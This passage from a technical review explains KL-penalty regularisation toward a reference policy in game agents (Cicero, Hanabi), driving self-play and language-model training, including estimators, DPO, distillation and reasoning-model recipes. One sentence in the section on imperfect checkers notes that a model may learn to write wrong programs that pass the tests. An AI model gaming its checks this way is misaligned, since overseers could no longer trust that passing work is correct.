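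### Cicero

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta agent that combines a language model with regularised planning. Cicero's imitation model predicts moves from the conversation as well as the board, so a promise changes the reference policy. The planner then estimates whether the player who made the promise would gain by breaking it.

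In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and it moves its fleet away as agreed. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, so it attacks with the fleet and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because moving them would make it too vulnerable. An imitation model alone would be less reliable here, because it can learn spurious correlations between what people write and what they do.

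For its own move, Cicero chooses the action with the highest value of u(a) + β ln π_ref(a), where u(a) is the action's expected value given its predictions of the other players' actions. It uses a β of 0.003 for this choice and larger values when predicting other players. The conversation therefore affects Cicero's predictions of others more than it restricts Cicero's own move. The value function came from self-play with a penalty for departing from human play, as in Diplodocus.

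Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing with an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the other players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second. The games tested only the complete system, with its language model and message filters, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

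### Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues also added the penalty to a search method for Hanabi. They used larger values of β than in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores go up to 25 rather than 1. At β = 10, search matched the imitation model's accuracy of about 64% in predicting human moves and raised its self-play score from 8.8 to 15.2. At β = 0.5, the score reached 23.1. Without a penalty, the score fell to 20.2 and accuracy to 25%. The score fell because each player's search assumed that the partner was still following the imitation model, and the penalty had kept both players close enough to the model for that to be roughly true.

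Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, developed this into piKL3, an agent designed to play with people. They first generated 250,000 games using regularised search with several values of β, and trained a new network on these games to represent players of different skill. They then trained a best response to that network, adding β ln π_ref(a) to each action's value, with β = 0.1, so that the agent would choose the more human action when two were about equally good. During games, a final search with a strong penalty for departing from the best response corrected its worst mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

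Hu and colleagues' baseline was an ordinary best response to the original imitation model. It averaged 23.2 points with that model, while two copies of the model scored 19.7 together. They suspected that the baseline scored so well with a mediocre partner because it had overfit. In the first experiment, each of 56 people of mixed ability played one game with each agent and one with a human expert.

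| Partner | Average score, all 56 players | Average score, 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 23.1 ± 0.6 |
| Ordinary best response | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 16.9 ± 2.4 |
| piKL3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

Both agents did better than the human experts with this mixed group, but experts did best with each other, since they shared well-known conventions. The difference between the agents was too small to conclude much from. In a second experiment, experts played more than 100 games with each agent. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the baseline (p = 0.097), and reached a perfect score in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the baseline (p = 0.058). Both differences favour regularisation, but neither is significant at the usual 5% level. Hu and colleagues also had too few games to test the three steps separately.

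Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) therefore uses human-regularised agents as stand-ins for people. It combines behavioural cloning with regularised reinforcement learning to build Hanabi partners that play better than pure imitation models while remaining human-like. Earlier stand-ins were private, so researchers could not easily compare their agents. However, the stand-ins are useful only to the extent that they resemble people, and a new agent could overfit to them just as a best response overfits to an imitation model.

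### StarCraft and driving

A human reference can also help an agent that has no need to cooperate or follow human conventions. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for two-player matches of the strategy game StarCraft II, reached expert human level in 2019. It started from policies trained on human games, then learned by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from them. Jacob and colleagues explain that this was done to help it explore and to keep its strategies diverse.

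Most of the tests with people date from 2022, and much of the recent work is on simulated driving. Drivers mainly want to reach their own destinations, but they depend on shared customs. A reward for arriving safely does not rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. GIGAFLOW, a self-play system from 2025, addressed this with nine separately tuned reward terms and by randomising various conditions. Human-regularised methods instead rely mostly on an imitation model to discourage such behaviour.

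In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) trained small driving policies by self-play with a reverse KL penalty toward a large imitation model. On a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic, plain self-play scored 0.710 for realism, self-play with a simpler imitation model as its reference scored 0.716, and SPACeR scored 0.741. The best pure imitation model scored 0.766 but had about 50 times as many parameters as SPACeR's policies and ran about a tenth as fast. Even a reference that scored only 0.636 led to a policy that scored 0.732.

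Chang and colleagues also rewarded the policy for each action's log-probability under the reference, and tested this reward and the KL penalty separately. Realism was 0.69 with the reward alone, slightly below the 0.70 of the version trained only on the task, and 0.73 with the KL penalty alone. The reward covers only the cross-entropy part of the KL divergence. Without the entropy part, which preserves the variety found in human driving, the policy concentrates on the most likely action.

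Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data a reference needs. They trained imitation models on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving, then used each one as a fixed reference for 20 billion steps of self-play, the equivalent of about 63 years on the road. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They tested the policies among recorded human traffic.

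| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Regularised self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Regularised self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Regularised self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Regularised self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. The remaining collisions were also less severe, with the share above 15 miles per hour at impact falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the regularised policies left the road more often, so with 30 minutes of data the share of trips completed without a collision or leaving the road was almost unchanged, at about 97%. They also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish an episode instead of 3.8. Some of the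 safety improvement may come from lower speed, which a designer could also encourage through the reward.

So little data is probably enough because self-play can amplify a slight preference. In the two-convention game, a poor imitation model that gives the human convention a probability of only 60% still leads to an equilibrium at β = 0.5 in which both players follow it 87% of the time. The model only has to indicate which convention people prefer, because the players' need to match each other strengthens that preference. Most of the driving skill also comes from self-play and the reward, and the trained policies did far better than the imitation models they used as references.

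Unlike Chang and colleagues, Cornelisse and colleagues used the forward KL, which does not rule out actions that the reference never takes. This may suit a reference trained on 30 minutes of driving, since so little data contains very few of the situations that call for unusual actions. However, they did not compare the two directions of the KL.

They also trained agents directly against the recorded traffic, which is the driving equivalent of a best response to a fixed model. These agents did better in recorded traffic, with at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of trips, but collided more often with copies of themselves, in 0.8% to 1.2% of trips. The recorded cars never react to the agent, so doing well among them is only partial evidence that an agent can coordinate with people. On the 200 most difficult interactions, the regularised agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and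 2.8%. Some of those collisions were practically unavoidable because a recorded car cut in front of the agent and left no time to brake.

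## How is the penalty applied to a language model?

In training from human feedback, a reward model scores each finished answer, and the designer subtracts the KL penalty from the score. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from just before reward training began. A language model can produce far too many texts for anyone to compute the KL divergence exactly, so designers estimate it. Some common ways of estimating it apply a different penalty from the one the designer intended, or none.

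### Training from human feedback

The process has three stages. In the first, *supervised fine-tuning*, the designer trains a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, often written by people. This is behavioural cloning on a small, selected dataset, and the resulting model usually serves as the reference policy.

In the second stage, people compare answers to the same prompt, and the designer trains a reward model r to predict their choices. The designer usually assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the rewards differ by 2, people prefer the higher-reward answer about 88% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four answers, to get more out of the time spent reading each prompt. They built the reward model from the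 language model, with a new final layer, because judging text requires understanding it.

In the third stage, the model answers new prompts and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO trains it on

r(x,y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

for each prompt x and answer y. Averaged over the model's own answers, this is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports how people rated models trained with different values of the penalty coefficient β. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. Lambert explains that the objective also rewarded these models for giving high probability to pretraining documents, because scores on public language benchmarks had fallen without this term.

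### From tokens to whole answers

The penalties on an answer's tokens add up to the penalty on the whole answer, as in any episode without discounting. The table shows this for a three-token answer with β = 0.1.

| Token | Probability under policy | Probability under reference | Log-ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.22 | −0.022 |
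| Third | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| Whole answer | 0.36 | 0.075 | 1.57 | 0.157 |

If the reward model scores this answer at 1.2, its reward after the penalty is 1.04. The second token adds a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference does. A whole answer can get a bonus for the same reason, but the average penalty over the policy's answers is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative.

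Implementations usually subtract the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the last token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Small differences add up over a long answer, so an average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

A designer can keep β constant or adjust it during training to hold the divergence near a target. Ziegler and colleagues limited each change in β to 2%, so β needs at least 35 updates to double and responds to lasting trends more than to noise in one batch. But adjusting β also changes the objective, so the designer doesn't know in advance which tilted policy the model is approaching.

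*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper on a large open-weight model, reports that the best strength for the KL penalty varied by domain and that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics.

### Three estimators

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000¹⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, so training has to estimate the divergence from the few answers it samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators. For a token a sampled from the policy, let u = π_ref(a)/π(a). Then

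k1 = −ln u

k2 = (ln u)² / 2

k3 = u − 1 − ln u

The first, k1, is the log-ratio from the table. Its average is the KL divergence by definition, but it is noisy because positive and negative values have to cancel. k3 adds u − 1 to k1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples and offsets much of the noise. k3 is never negative, because ln u is at most u − 1. k2 is never negative either, but its average only approximates the KL divergence.

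A coin can stand for a model with two tokens. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each estimator for a single toss, with a fair coin as the reference.

| Policy | True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% heads | 0.0201 | 0.0201 ± 0.199 | 0.0199 ± 0.004 | 0.0201 ± 0.005 |
| 90% heads | 0.368 | 0.368 ± 0.659 | 0.285 ± 0.337 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |

Near the reference, k2 and k3 are far more precise than k1. Further away, k2 is 23% too low and k3 is slightly noisier than k1. Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of bell curves. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. When the true divergence was 0.5, it was 2 times for k1 and 1.7 times for k3.

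k3 can also become unstable when u is the ratio for a whole answer. If the reference favours an answer by 20 nats, u is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) deals with models that don't write one token at a time and so need a ratio for the whole answer. It uses k2 for this reason, and found in a Sudoku experiment that the choice of estimator was crucial for stable learning.

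All three estimators use only the probability of the sampled token, although the network computes one for every token in the vocabulary. Summing over the vocabulary gives the exact divergence at each position, so the only remaining randomness is in the preceding text. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* develops this approach, which is unbiased and has lower variance than k1. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) describes the extra computation as negligible, but Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, note that storing the full distributions takes a lot of memory. They compute the divergence exactly for the k most likely tokens and estimate the rest from one sampled token.

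### In the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong effect on training. Training follows a *gradient*, the direction in which small changes to the network's weights change some quantity fastest. To raise the expected reward, the algorithm makes each sampled answer more or less likely in proportion to its reward, which it treats as a fixed number. A designer can include the KL estimate in that number or add the estimate to the *loss*, the quantity that the software differentiates directly.

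These choices differ because the policy affects the divergence in two ways. It determines which tokens the model samples, and it also determines the log-ratio of each one. For an unbiased estimator k, the full gradient is therefore

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ k ∇ln π ] + E_π[ ∇k ]

Placing k in the reward gives only the first term, and placing it in the loss gives only the second.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the resulting gradients. For k1, the second term averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the right gradient, but putting it in the loss only adds noise. In the loss, k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), while k2 gives the right gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence.

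We can check this on the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The true reverse KL rises with a slope of 2.20 as the probability of heads increases. The table shows the slope that training would use.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.20 | 0 |
| k2 | −1.12 | 2.20 |
| k3 | −2.25 | 4.44 |

A negative slope moves the coin further from the reference. k3 is large for tokens that the policy chooses too rarely compared with the reference, so subtracting it from the reward makes the policy choose them even less often.

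GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, normally puts k3 in the loss. For a single decision, its target is therefore the forward-KL optimum, which at β = 1 gives C about twice as much probability in the three-action example. Tang and Munos consider this a bug. They point out that multiplying the term u − 1 in k3 by any constant would leave the estimate unbiased but scale the penalty by that constant, so the regularisation is an accidental result of how the estimator reduces noise.

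When an answer has several tokens, a loss that adds up each token's own divergence also ignores how a token changes what comes later. Suppose a model begins its answer with "yes" or "no" equally often, as the reference does. After "yes" it continues exactly like the reference, but after "no" its next token diverges by 0.37 nats. Saying "yes" more often would reduce the divergence of the whole answer. The sequence-level gradient includes this incentive, but the gradient of the summed loss omits it.

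### What the experiments found

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on freshly sampled answers to mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator | Position | Gradient for the whole answer | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
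| k1 | Loss | Zero on average | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative gains for Qwen were 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, they were 16% and 4%. Some of this advantage may come from a weaker effective penalty. The same β does not give both versions the same penalty strength, as the slopes for the coin show, and lowering β improved the scores of both.

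When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at a given divergence. They suggest this is because the model stayed close to the reference, where the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal.

Zhang and Ba argue against the sequence-level penalty for reasoning models because it penalises each token for all later divergence, which they found unhelpful when answers are long and rewards are reliable. They recommend a token-level loss with a corrected gradient. One of their estimators multiplies k3 by a factor that always equals 1 but whose gradient is ∇ln π, which restores the missing term for each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes a similar fix that has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2.

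Zhang and Ba combined their top-k estimator with a reference that slowly follows the policy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 53.9% on the OlympiadBench mathematics test, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. On HotpotQA, where a 3-billion-parameter model answers questions with a search engine, the score rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. These results reflect both changes, so they don't show how much the estimator contributed. Shah and colleagues' results don't show this either, because their token-level version enforced the forward KL. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model.

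### Samples from an older policy

Generating answers is slow, so training often reuses a batch for several updates or collects answers while the model is still changing. The samples then come from an older policy, π_old. On these samples, k3 is still never negative, but it no longer estimates either KL, according to PyTorch's documentation of its k3 function.

The standard correction multiplies each token's term by w = π(a)/π_old(a), the ratio that PPO clips. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, showed that GRPO's KL term leaves this weight out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds it and differentiates w × k3. Working through the derivative gives

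∇(w k3) = w ln( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) ∇ln π(a)

so the weight also repairs the token-level gradient. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives it 0.1. Uncorrected k3 pushes that token's probability up with a force of u = 1,000, while the corrected version replaces this with ln 1,000, or about 6.9, times w. *DeepSeek-V3.2* blames the very large weights for noisy updates and unstable training.

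This correction still doesn't account for the earlier part of each answer, which also came from the older policy. As *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, a full correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens so far. That product is usually too noisy to use. If each ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, the product over 1,000 tokens still averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 145.

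*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows how to avoid these weights by using the KL penalty. At the optimum, reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every answer, as with the value of 0.56 for all three actions. Subtracting the average over a group of answers then leaves zero for each one, so the update doesn't move the model away from the optimum, whichever policy produced the answers. Without a penalty this fails, because the rewards remain unequal. The paper proves that, for a broad class of updates, training can stay at the optimum only with full-answer weights or with a KL penalty and the right baseline. The second option doesn't reproduce the true gradient away from the optimum, and the paper's guarantee for learning from limited data requires the data to cover every policy the model might adopt.

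The penalty is also more useful when the samples are older. Shah and colleagues trained models on answers from policies up to 20 updates behind the current one. Adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilised training, although both have biased gradients in this setting.

### Direct preference optimisation

The tilting formula gives the best policy for a known reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) inverts it to find the reward for which a given policy would be best:

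r(x,y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. A designer can then train the policy directly on human comparisons by minimising

−ln σ( β ln( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β ln( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

where y_w is the answer that people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. This method, *DPO*, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

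In the three-action example at β = 1, the tilted policy raises the probability of C from 0.05 to 0.21 and lowers that of A from 0.70 to 0.40. The log-ratios are 1.44 for C and −0.56 for A, and they differ by 2, as do the two rewards. If people choose C over A 88% of the time, as those rewards imply, the tilted policy fits their choices perfectly.

*Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than existing methods, including PPO, with almost no tuning. It leaves open how well DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with a separate reward model. DPO applies the penalty less directly, because the policy doesn't generate answers during training. If one answer is preferred in every comparison in the data, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so a positive β does not by itself limit the divergence. The loss depends only on that gap,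 so both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert describes a variant that helps prevent this by adding a reward for giving the preferred answer a high probability.

### KL-regularised Q-learning

Brown and colleagues apply the same inversion to each token. Their method, KLQ, defines the Q-value of token a after text s as

Q(s,a) = β ln( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s)

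where a small addition to the language model estimates V(s). This solves a practical problem for Q-learning, which would otherwise have to learn the value of every token from scratch. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so all tokens have the same Q-value and the model still writes as well as it did before.

Unlike DPO, KLQ keeps the reward model and samples new answers. It trains Q to predict the penalised return, and because Q contains the policy, training it also improves the policy. The reward comes only at the end of an answer, so KLQ uses estimates that carry information about it back over many tokens at once. Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO with KL penalties toward both the previous policy and the reference.

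The comparison between KLQ and PPO used models with 1 billion parameters, which summarised Reddit posts and answered in dialogues. KLQ matched PPO on the penalised objective for the same computation per update, and another language model acting as judge preferred KLQ's answers more often. It is unclear whether this advantage would hold for larger models.

### On-policy distillation

A designer can also drop the reward and keep only the divergence. In *on-policy distillation*, a small student model writes answers, and training reduces the reverse KL from the student to a larger teacher model. The teacher replaces the reference, and the optimal student would copy it exactly. Penalised reward training also reduces a reverse KL, from the trained policy to the tilted policy π*. The difference is that a designer can run the teacher to get its probability for every token, which isn't possible with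 π*.

*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a method in which a teacher model grades each token of a student's own attempts, and compares it with two alternatives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the student gets feedback only on whether its finished answer is right, not on which step went wrong. Training on the teacher's own answers gives feedback on every token, but only in situations the teacher gets into, so a student that makes an early mistake the teacher never makes has no example of how to recover. Lu reports that on-policy distillation's denser feedback greatly improves efficiency, and that the method can restore behaviour a model lost while learning new knowledge.

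The choice of gradient matters more in distillation than in reward training that stays near the reference, because a student may start far from its teacher. Tang and Munos distilled a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. Putting k3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL, while a token-level loss with the correct gradient reduced it steadily. The full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. That gradient worked better still when they reduced its noise, either by subtracting the average of the other answers in the batch or by penalising each token only for the divergence from that point on.

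## Do reasoning models still need the penalty?

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and many recipes for training them no longer penalise divergence from the starting model. Training can be stable without the penalty if the designer keeps training under control in other ways, and penalising divergence from a fixed reference can limit how much a model improves. But several teams found that without a small penalty, training collapsed or the model lost some of its other abilities.

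### Training on checkable answers

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* replaces the reward model with a program that checks each answer. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known solution, and for code, it runs tests. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

This weakens one of the main reasons for the penalty, which was to keep the policy within the range of text where a reward model's scores are meaningful. A correct final answer is correct however unusual the working. Useful working may also look very different from what the starting model tends to write. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty for this reason.

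In theory, the divergence can be small. If the starting model solves a problem with probability p, a policy can answer correctly every time by dropping the wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions. Its divergence from the starting model is ln(1/p), or 4.6 nats when p is 1%. At β = 0.001 the penalty is about 0.005, while the expected reward rises by 0.99. In practice, training also changes the wording and style throughout the answer. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, started from models that wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. Over 10,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 500 nats, which makes the penalty at β = 0.001 half the reward for a correct answer.

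Checkers also make mistakes, especially with code, where the tests cover only some cases. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a checker that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. In their model, errors only slow learning down as long as the checker accepts a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, but accuracy falls if it accepts a larger share of the wrong ones. Accuracy would therefore still rise with a checker that accepts 95% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. Experiments with artificial errors on Python problems showed the same reversal between rising and falling accuracy. But these rates can change during training, because a model may learn to write the kinds of wrong programs that pass.

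### The case for dropping it

*DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, without the penalty and reached 50% on AIME 2024. Its first run with GRPO had reached 30%, and a model that DeepSeek trained from the same base had reached 47%. This shows that a strong reasoning model can do without the penalty. *DAPO* attributes the 20-point gain over its first run to five other changes and doesn't compare training with and without the penalty, so its results don't show that removing the penalty helped.

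Hu and colleagues did make that comparison, using PPO and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They tried a KL penalty in the reward, one in the loss, and neither. Training with neither was the most stable, gave the best average score on three benchmarks and led to longer answers. It also removed the need to run a reference model. They got a similar result when they removed the KL loss for a Llama 3.1 model that had already learned from worked solutions. Their largest model, trained without a penalty, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH500. DeepSeek's model scored 47.0% and 91.6% after ten times as many training steps.

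He and colleagues tested the penalty on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They first trained it with β = 0.001, then continued from the result in two separate runs, one with the same β and one with no penalty. In the penalised run, the divergence from the original model quickly fell toward zero and the AIME score improved little further, so they left the penalty out of their final recipe. Their 7B model averaged 57.5% on two mathematics competitions and a coding test, up from 43.6% before training.

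The optimal policy probably can't explain such a strong pull, since at β = 0.001 the reward for a correct answer far exceeds the penalty on the few nats of divergence it requires. A likelier cause is that the reward gives little information about which of 10,000 tokens helped, while the penalty acts on every token separately. The imbalance can grow as the model improves. When all the answers to a problem get the same reward, they contribute nothing to GRPO's reward gradient but can still contribute to the penalty gradient. This almost never happens in a group of 16 answers at a success rate of 50%, but at 95% about 44% of groups are entirely correct. He et al. discard groups with identical rewards partly because the penalty would still act on them.

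### The case for keeping it

The main argument for a small penalty is that it keeps the model's answers varied. When the answers in a group are nearly identical, GRPO has little to learn from. Rad and colleagues show that, without a penalty, their idealised version of GRPO eventually settles on whichever kind of correct solution was most likely at the start. The optimum under a KL penalty keeps all the correct solutions in their original proportions.

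In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. With plain GRPO and no penalty, the model's entropy dropped sharply early in training. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the problem, as did an adaptive entropy bonus and *clip-higher*, a technique from *DAPO* that raises only the upper clipping limit. With the usual limit of 0.2, updates on one batch stop raising a token's probability once it has gone from 0.01 to 0.012, whereas DAPO's limit of 0.28 allows 0.0128. The team combined clip-higher with the penalty and trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. The comparison supports the penalty as one way to preserve entropy, but it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed to the final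 scores.

Other teams report that training failed without the penalty. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty. Setting β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this, but the paper suggests that the cause may be specific to its task.

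Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, found a trade-off in using the KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which takes both images and text. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the model scored 57.8% before training, 60.5% after GRPO with the penalty and 64.1% after GRPO without it. However, the unpenalised run later got worse while the penalised run kept improving, and the penalised model did better on general tests. Hong and colleagues attribute both the later decline and the weaker general results to forgetting.

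### What explains the disagreement?

The NVIDIA team suggest that dropping the penalty mostly suits pretrained models, whereas their own starting model could already reason coherently. The table gives reason to doubt this explanation.

| Study | Starting model | Other safeguards | Result without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Pretrained 7B | One update per batch | Stable, with higher scores |
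| He and colleagues | Distilled 7B | Two updates per batch, adaptive entropy bonus | Continued improvement |
| Liu, Diao and colleagues | Distilled 1.5B | Standard clipping | Entropy collapse |
| Zhang and Ba | Distilled 1.5B and pretrained 3B | Clip-higher | Training collapse |
| Hong and colleagues | Instruction-tuned 3B, with images | Standard clipping | Higher peak, later decline |

He et al. started from a distilled model in the same family as NVIDIA's and got better results without the penalty. Model size doesn't determine whether the penalty is needed either, because Hu et al. also trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters successfully without one.

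Training length matters in some cases, as the late decline in Hong and colleagues' run shows. But He and colleagues also trained a 7B model for 2,700 steps without a penalty or an entropy bonus, and it reached 69.2% on AIME 2024. They made only one update per batch of answers in that run. With several updates per batch, entropy collapsed faster and test scores were generally worse. The task may matter too, since both visual studies had trouble without the penalty, but so did some text-only studies.

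Other safeguards explain the results best. Most successful runs without a penalty used fresh answers for every update, clip-higher or an entropy bonus, each of which can partly replace the penalty. However, Zhang and Ba used clip-higher and still saw collapse. No study has varied the starting model, the number of updates per batch and the penalty together, so this explanation remains tentative.

The findings of He and colleagues and the NVIDIA team are also more compatible than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues used a β ten times larger than the NVIDIA team's, and kept the original model as the reference even after the policy had moved away from it. The NVIDIA team also found that a fixed reference eventually restricts learning, and replaced theirs during training.

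### Resetting or averaging the reference

In NVIDIA's *reference reset* procedure, the designer trains with a small penalty and regularly tests the model on held-out problems. If scores fall or stop rising, or if the divergence suddenly jumps, the designer copies the current policy into the reference, clears the optimiser's record of past gradients and continues. Liu, Diao and colleagues did this several times over eight successive runs. In one case, the coding score dropped sharply, then recovered after a reset. They often also changed the training data, the reward or the length limit between runs, so it's hard to tell how much the resets alone helped.

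After the reference is reset to a copy of the current policy, the penalty limits divergence only from that copy. As with trust-region updates, small changes can still add up to a large one. Resets can also preserve flaws, because any flaw in the copied policy becomes part of the new reference.

A *moving-average reference* changes gradually instead. Zhang and Ba update the reference's weights w_ref toward the policy's weights w by

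w_ref ← ρ w_ref + (1 − ρ) w

where ρ is slightly below 1. They recommend ρ = 0.99 with an update every 10 training steps. If the policy stopped changing, the reference would close half the gap in about 690 steps.

Their analysis shows what this limits. Suppose the reward gradient stays constant and the reference updates at every step. The reference then follows the policy at a fixed distance, and the penalty slows the policy's movement to a fraction

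(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + c)

of its speed without a penalty. Here c is the learning rate times β times a measure of how strongly the weights affect the policy's probabilities. With ρ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the policy moves at half speed. A fixed reference corresponds to ρ = 1, for which the fraction is zero, so the policy eventually stops. A moving average therefore limits the speed of drift but not the total distance. If c is greater than ρ, the distance between the two starts to oscillate, and above 1 + ρ it grows without limit.

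Replacing the fixed reference with a moving average raised the mean score of Zhang and Ba's search-engine model on seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Their improved KL estimators then raised it to about 42%, so how they computed the penalty mattered more in this test than which reference they used.

Hong and colleagues keep the reference fixed but weaken the penalty on correct answers to hard problems. If a fraction d of the answers in a group is wrong, they multiply β for the correct ones by 1 − exp(e(d − 1)), where e is about 2.72, and leave the full penalty on the wrong ones. When half the answers are wrong, the correct ones get 74% of the usual penalty. When only one of eight is correct, that one gets 29%. This raised the MathVista score to 66.1%, higher than with the ordinary penalty or with none. The method still keeps the model close to the reference on easier problems, where moving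 away gains less.

### Forgetting

Reinforcement learning may preserve a model's other abilities even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO, which used a 0/1 reward and no KL term. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO lost less performance on unrelated tests.

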